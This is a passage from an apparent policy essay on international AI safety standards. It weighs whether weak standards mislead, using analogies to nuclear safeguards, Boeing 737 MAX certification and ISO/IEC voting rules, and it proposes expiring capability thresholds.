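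An agreement on AI training would be harder to enforce than nuclear safeguards in one respect. Safeguards mainly apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep theirs. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse inspectors. Aviation may be a better comparison for AI products, because a large market can refuse them as an airport refuses an airline. The comparison is less useful for models that a company trains and uses at home.

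### Whether a weak standard does harm

A weak standard can mislead people who rely on it. A hospital might take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a model is safe, although the auditor checked only the company's management processes. Mutual recognition can spread such a mistake to other countries. Regulators around the world relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flaw in its flight-control software. Two crashes killed 346 people before the United States grounded the plane in March 2019.

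A minimum can also become the most that anyone does. Once meeting a standard satisfies the law, a company has little legal reason to exceed it, and competitors may undercut one that does. World trade rules could then make it harder for a country to require more.

Committees sometimes tighten weak standards later, as defenders of those standards argue, but in the following two cases the change came only after outsiders had exposed a failure. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors more information and access to more places. But each country had to accept it separately, and some still have not. The mobile industry took years to remove the broken A5/2 cipher.

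The reply is therefore more convincing for standards whose flaws show up in use. A poor incident-report form still produces reports, and readers will notice what is missing from them. A poor capability threshold makes its flaws harder to find, because it gives a company permission to release a model and a reason to stop testing it. It seems sensible to accept a modest reporting standard now and to demand much more before agreeing to a threshold.

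If governments do want an early threshold, they could give it an expiry date. ISO and IEC rules make it much easier to block a text than to pass one, which normally protects an outdated standard from revision. If a threshold lapsed after a year, its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. A determined minority could also block the renewal of a good threshold, so national laws would need a fallback for any period without one.
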